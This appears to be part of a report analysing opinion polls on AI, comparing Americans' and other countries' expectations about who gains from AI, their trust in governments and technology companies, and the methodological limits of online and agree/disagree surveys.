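How people want to share the money from AI depends heavily on the question they are asked. Just Capital found that almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, although the youngest respondents leaned towards public ownership stakes, investment funds and retraining. In Blue Rose's poll, only 17% favoured giving people money directly, while 54% preferred the government to make sure there were new jobs. But Blue Rose asked how to protect people from job losses, and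 Just Capital asked how to share out wealth, so the same person could reasonably favour jobs in one poll and cash in the other.

Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026) reports that the share of the public expecting AI to have a positive effect on economic growth rose from 47% in autumn 2025 to 59% in summer 2026. In the same series of surveys, 63% of the public wanted companies to reinvest AI-driven profit gains in workers, while 72% of corporate leaders favoured research and development and 54% favoured returns to shareholders. If corporate leaders act on their answers, that would support the view of the workers who told Ipsos that owners would gain most.

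People can expect AI to increase growth without expecting it to improve the economy. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of a probability panel in February and March, 19% expected AI to have a positive impact on "the economy" over ten years, and 38% expected a negative one. The two pollsters used different samples and answer options, which may explain much of the contrast. People may also think of growth as the total amount of money and of the economy as jobs, prices and pay. Someone who expects AI to bring more growth but fewer jobs could then give the two pollsters opposite answers.

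### Governments and power

Governments could gain from AI in ways other than income, such as watching people more closely or needing fewer officials and soldiers to carry out orders. American pollsters have rarely asked about this. They more often ask whether people trust the government with AI or fear it.

Between 12 and 15 June 2026, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, whether Big Tech or big government was the greater threat to the country's future. More chose Big Tech (52%) than big government (47%). In 2019, 58% had chosen big government and 35% Big Tech. Donald Trump was president in both years, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the reversal. Fewer people declined to choose in 2026, which accounts for some of the increase for Big Tech.

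Chris Anderson, one of the pollsters, attributes the shift to AI and says that voters are "reevaluating where power resides". That is plausible, but voters could have been thinking of social media or online shopping, which "Big Tech" also includes. They were also choosing the greater threat, so a voter who picked Big Tech might still expect AI to make the government much more powerful, and one who picked big government might have been thinking of taxes.

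Other questions about government measure confidence or approval. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites Fox News polls in which 39% of voters in 2023 and 36% in January 2026 were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that more voters disapproved than approved of every government use of AI her survey tested, in areas such as law enforcement and immigration. In the Annenberg survey, 24% expected AI to make government services more effective and 31% expected it to make them less effective, though a government could gain power over its citizens even if its services got worse.

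Of these pollsters, YouGov (2026) came closest to asking about state power, in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April. It showed each respondent ten possible results of AI, chosen at random from a list of fifteen, and asked how concerned they were about each. Of those asked, 52% were very concerned and 23% somewhat concerned about "an increase in the power of surveillance states", compared with 46% and 28% for "the concentration of power in technology companies".

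Americans are thus about equally uneasy about both kinds of power. But people can be very concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a plane crash, and some respondents may have taken "surveillance states" to mean China rather than the United States. YouGov did not ask whether respondents expected AI to make their own government more powerful.

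## How expectations differ between countries

In international polls, Americans are among the least hopeful about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) summarises the fifth wave of the company's annual AI Monitor survey. Between 20 March and 3 April 2026, Ipsos asked 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks. On average 55% agreed, but the share ranged from 85% in China and 80% in India to 38% in the United States and 34% in Canada.

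People in Asia and Latin America were more positive on average, while Europeans and North Americans were more often nervous. This pattern predates ChatGPT. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) reported the first wave of the series, which covered 28 countries.

### Changes since 2025

Ipsos (2025) reported an average of 56% across 30 countries, so the average fell by one point in 2026, but the list of countries also changed. The published 2025 results did not include China, and the average counts each country equally, whatever its population. Without China, the 2026 average would be about 54%.

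India's figure rose from 67% to 80%, but Ipsos changed how it interviewed people there. In 2025 it interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, whereas the 2026 figure comes from online interviews. Allowing for both changes, agreement elsewhere probably fell by about two points.

Agreement fell from 42% to 38% in the United States and from 40% to 34% in Canada. Ipsos says a national sample of 1,000 is accurate to within 3.5 points, so two such samples need to differ by about five points before the difference is unlikely to be chance. The six-point fall in Canada therefore looks real, but the four-point fall in the United States may not be. The American figure was 37% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, close to the current 38%.

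Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives average agreement as 55% in 2024 and 59% in 2025. Across the 30 countries in Ipsos's own 2025 report, agreement rose half as much, from about 54% to 56%. Stanford HAI's average includes data for China that Ipsos supplied separately, but this cannot explain the whole difference between the 2025 figures. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, adding China would have raised Ipsos's average only to about 57%, since (30 × 56 + 100)/31 = 57.4. Stanford HAI must also have calculated its average differently.

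Comparing the same countries over time avoids this problem. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) did so for the 26 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, and found that 18 had become more positive.

### Jobs and national economies

In the 2026 AI Monitor, people were more optimistic about AI's effect on their own job than on their country's job market. An average of 40% of people with a job expected AI to make their job better over the next three to five years, and 15% expected it to make their job worse. For the job market in their country, 29% expected an improvement and 40% expected it to get worse.

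The gap between what people expect for their own jobs and for the job market has grown. In 2025, 38% expected their own jobs to get better and 16% expected them to get worse, while 31% expected the job market to get better and 35% expected it to get worse. So workers in many countries seem to share the American tendency to expect more harm to others than to themselves.

Countries differ even more on how they expect AI to affect the national economy than on its benefits in general. In China, 77% of respondents expected AI to improve the economy, compared with 14% in Canada.

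In South Korea, people's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to who they expect to gain from it. In 2025, 67% of South Koreans told Ipsos that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Only 14% expected AI to improve the job market, the lowest share in any of the 30 countries, and 53% expected it to make the job market worse. Later that year, in Ipsos's survey for Google, more than 60% of South Koreans chose the hopeful statement, that AI would create jobs and help workers. Some may have been thinking of new ways of working, which the statement also mentioned, rather than the number of jobs. Even so, either result alone would give a misleading picture of what South Koreans expect for workers.

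### Whether "people like me" will benefit

The Google survey comes closer to measuring what people expect for themselves. In Nigeria, 94% of respondents thought "people like me" were likely to benefit from AI, as did 82% in India, compared with 51% in France and 49% in the United States. The table compares these answers with several others from the same survey. The totals are sums of the rounded percentages that Ipsos published.

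| Country | People like me likely to benefit | Workers likely to benefit | At least some confidence in technology companies | At least some confidence in own government | Used AI in past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 94% | 92% | 94% | 68% | 88% |
| United Arab Emirates | 86% | 76% | 91% | 94% | 84% |
| South Africa | 83% | 79% | 88% | 58% | 72% |
| India | 82% | 74% | 90% | 86% | 86% |
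| Mexico | 80% | 79% | 85% | 66% | 67% |
| South Korea | 73% | 69% | 87% | 73% | 72% |
| Germany | 56% | 43% | 62% | 46% | 56% |
| Canada | 52% | 55% | 58% | 53% | 60% |
| Japan | 52% | 62% | 74% | 42% | 46% |
| France | 51% | 55% | 54% | 29% | 58% |
| United States | 49% | 51% | 48% | 31% | 54% |

Americans were the least likely to think AI would benefit people like themselves. Germany was the only one of the 21 countries where fewer than half thought workers were likely to benefit. In Japan, more people thought AI was likely to benefit workers than people like themselves, and even more (72%) thought it was likely to benefit society as a whole.

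Most of the countries at the top of the table are poorer than those at the bottom. But many Americans expect AI to favour rich countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 51% of Americans surveyed in June thought AI would increase the gap between rich and poor countries. Only 7% thought it would reduce the gap, while 16% expected little difference and 25% were unsure. People with a bachelor's degree were more likely to expect a wider gap (62%) than those without one (46%), as were Democrats (60%) compared with Republicans (45%).

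Nigerians who expect to benefit from AI and Americans who expect it to widen the gap between richer and poorer countries could both be right. If AI raised incomes by 5% in Nigeria and 10% in the United States, Nigerians would benefit and the gap would widen. Pew asked only Americans about the gap, so its result does not show whether people in poorer countries expect to fall further behind.

### Confidence in companies and governments

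Whether people expect to benefit from AI may depend partly on whether they think those in charge of it are competent and well-meaning. Google's survey measured people's confidence in technology companies, and in their country's government, to oversee the development of AI "in the best interest of the public". In the United Arab Emirates, 94% had at least some confidence in the government, compared with 31% in the United States and 29% in France. For technology companies, the figures were 91%, 48% and 54%.

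The answer options may make confidence look higher than it is. These totals combine "total confidence", "a lot" and "some", leaving only two less favourable answers. Only 7% of Americans and 7% of French people had total or a lot of confidence in their government, compared with 78% of people in the Emirates. Reluctance to criticise the government to a pollster may also have raised the Emirati figure.

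In 19 of the 21 countries, more people had at least some confidence in technology companies than in the government. The reverse was true in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, by small margins. The 2025 AI Monitor, however, found more trust in governments. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. The questions were about different tasks. People may think that technology companies understand AI better than ministers do, but still not want those companies to hold their data.

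Pew surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, and in the median country 55% of respondents trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). The share was 89% in India, 70% in Germany and 64% in Canada, but only 44% in the United States and 22% in Greece. The German and Canadian figures are well above those in Google's survey. Pew asked about people's "country" and Google about the "government", so Pew's respondents may have been thinking of courts and regulators, and Google's of the politicians in office.

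### What might explain the differences

Ipsos explains these differences mainly by what people expect AI to do for their economies. Carmichael (2025) points out in *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* that the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those most likely to think it will help their economies. Ipsos's national figures for 2025 fit this well. Across the 30 countries, the correlation between expecting AI to help the economy and seeing more benefits than drawbacks is 0.86, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

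South Korea is one clear exception. South Koreans were about as likely as Americans to expect AI to help their economy (29% against 28%), but far more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in it (67% against 42%). The link between these two opinions also doesn't explain why people are hopeful, because expecting AI to help the economy is itself a hopeful opinion about AI. People who have seen rapid growth and new technology arrive together might well expect the same from AI, but none of these surveys tested that.

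Ipsos also looked at trust in the government to regulate AI, which in 2025 was lowest in the United States. This trust has a correlation of 0.78 with seeing more benefits than drawbacks, a little weaker than the correlation for the economy. In Google's survey, expecting people like oneself to benefit has a correlation of 0.80 with confidence in the government and 0.88 with confidence in technology companies.

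Attitudes to AI also seem to be linked to trust within countries. Poushter and colleagues found that in 19 countries, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely than mainly concerned people to trust their own country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of the more excited group had this trust, compared with 16% of the mainly concerned group.

But trust in government cannot fully explain the differences between countries. South Africans had only slightly more confidence in their government than Canadians did (58% against 53%), but were 31 percentage points more likely to think people like them would benefit. It is also uncertain whether trust in government makes people more optimistic about AI or the reverse. Someone who thinks AI is mostly harmless sees less need for strict regulation, and may find it easier to believe that the government will handle it.

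Use of AI has the closest relationship with personal hopes, with a correlation of 0.90 across the 21 countries between using AI and expecting people like oneself to benefit. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* similarly reports that people in emerging economies use AI more, trust it more and have already seen more benefits from it. People who find AI useful have good reason to expect more from it, but people who expect a lot are also more likely to try it.

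How much people use AI explains differences within a country less well than differences between countries. Young Americans use chatbots more than older Americans do, but are more likely to expect AI to harm them. The link between awareness and excitement is also inconsistent. In many of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited about it. But people in richer countries have generally heard more about AI, and half of Americans were mainly concerned.

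Ipsos also suggests that expectations differ because some publics want to change the status quo and others want to protect it. A young worker in a fast-growing city may hope that AI will open up careers, while a salaried professional in a rich country may see it mainly as a threat to a comfortable life. This is plausible, but Ipsos did not ask people whether they wanted change and then compare their views of AI. The explanation fits the United States poorly. Most Americans told Blue Rose that things were rigged for the elite, which suggests they are not content with the status quo, and upper-income Americans, who have more to protect, are more hopeful about AI than everyone else.

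Ipsos checked whether the differences between countries mostly reflected their median ages and found that they did not.

### Who answers online surveys

Online samples probably exaggerate the differences between rich and poor countries. In 2025 Ipsos warned that its samples in 12 countries, including Indonesia, Mexico, South Africa and Thailand, were more urban, more educated or better off than the population. Its Indian sample covered only part of the urban population. Of the 13 countries where people were most likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI that year, only South Korea had a sample that Ipsos considered representative of adults under 75. All of the 16 least positive countries except Ireland had such a sample.

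The effect is easiest to see in Nigeria. In Google's online survey, 88% of Nigerian respondents had used an AI tool in the past year and only 5% said they knew nothing about AI. When Pew interviewed Nigerians face to face a few months earlier, 32% had heard or read nothing at all about it. Similarly, 86% of Indian respondents in the online survey used AI, while 35% in Pew's had heard nothing about it. Even a rapid spread of AI use during 2025 would surely not explain gaps this large. The 94% of Nigerians in the online survey who expected people like them to benefit were therefore talking about people who are online and mostly already use AI.

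This also weakens the evidence that using AI explains optimism about it. If online panels in poorer countries attract enthusiasts, surveys will overstate both use and optimism in those countries, which strengthens the correlation. Stanford HAI notes that adoption measured across whole populations rises with national income, the reverse of what online surveys of workers suggest. In one such survey, which covered 47 countries, national differences remained after controlling for age and education. That makes the differences between online populations more credible, but it provides little evidence about people who are offline.

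Surveys with wider coverage have also found less optimism in poorer countries. In 2021 Gallup polled 125,000 people in 121 countries for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The foundation's *The world is split on its trust in artificial intelligence* reports that 39% expected AI to mostly help people in their country over the next 20 years and 28% expected it to mostly harm them, with distrust common in low-income regions. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks* (2020), a 2019 poll found that expectations of harm were highest in Latin America and the Caribbean (49%), slightly above North America (47%), and lowest in East Asia (11%). Yet Latin America is now among the regions Ipsos finds relatively hopeful. The 2019 question mentioned "machines or robots", and both earlier polls took place before most people had used a chatbot,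 so opinion may have changed since.

### Habits of answering

People in some countries may be more inclined than people in others to agree with whatever a pollster reads out. This could affect answers to the AI Monitor's main question, which asks whether people agree with a favourable statement about AI. In 2025, 65% of Indians agreed that AI products made them excited and 65% agreed that they made them nervous, so at least 30% must have agreed with both (65 + 65 − 100). In Japan, only 46% agreed with the first statement and 29% with the second.

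Mixed feelings about AI are common and reasonable, so agreeing with both statements does not prove that people tend to agree with any statement they are shown. Ipsos could test for this tendency by asking half of each country's sample whether AI has more drawbacks than benefits, and the other half the reverse. If many people in both halves agreed, that country's results would need to be given less weight. The tendency cannot easily explain the 63-point gap between China and Canada on the economy, because that question asked people to choose between "better", "worse" and "the same".

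Pew's 25-country survey avoids the agreement problem and the reliance on online volunteers. Pew interviewed people by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in most of the poorer ones, and asked its usual question about concern and excitement. Answers still differed between countries, with half of Americans and Italians more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans.

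Poushter and colleagues found much less enthusiasm than Ipsos did. Only 14% of Indonesians were mainly excited about AI and 32% were mainly concerned, although 85% of Ipsos's Indonesian respondents had seen more benefits than drawbacks that spring. In Brazil, 48% were mainly concerned, nearly as many as in the United States. Israel had the largest share of people who were mainly excited, at 29%.

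Pew's figures for concern are low in some countries partly because many people had no view. Pew Research Center (2025) shows that 26% of Indians and 20% of Nigerians did not answer the question, compared with 1% of Americans. Among Indians who did answer, about 26% were mainly concerned and 22% mainly excited, a much more even split than in the United States, where concern outnumbered excitement by five to one. Ipsos found a far more positive view in India a year later, when 80% of Indians said that AI had more benefits than drawbacks.
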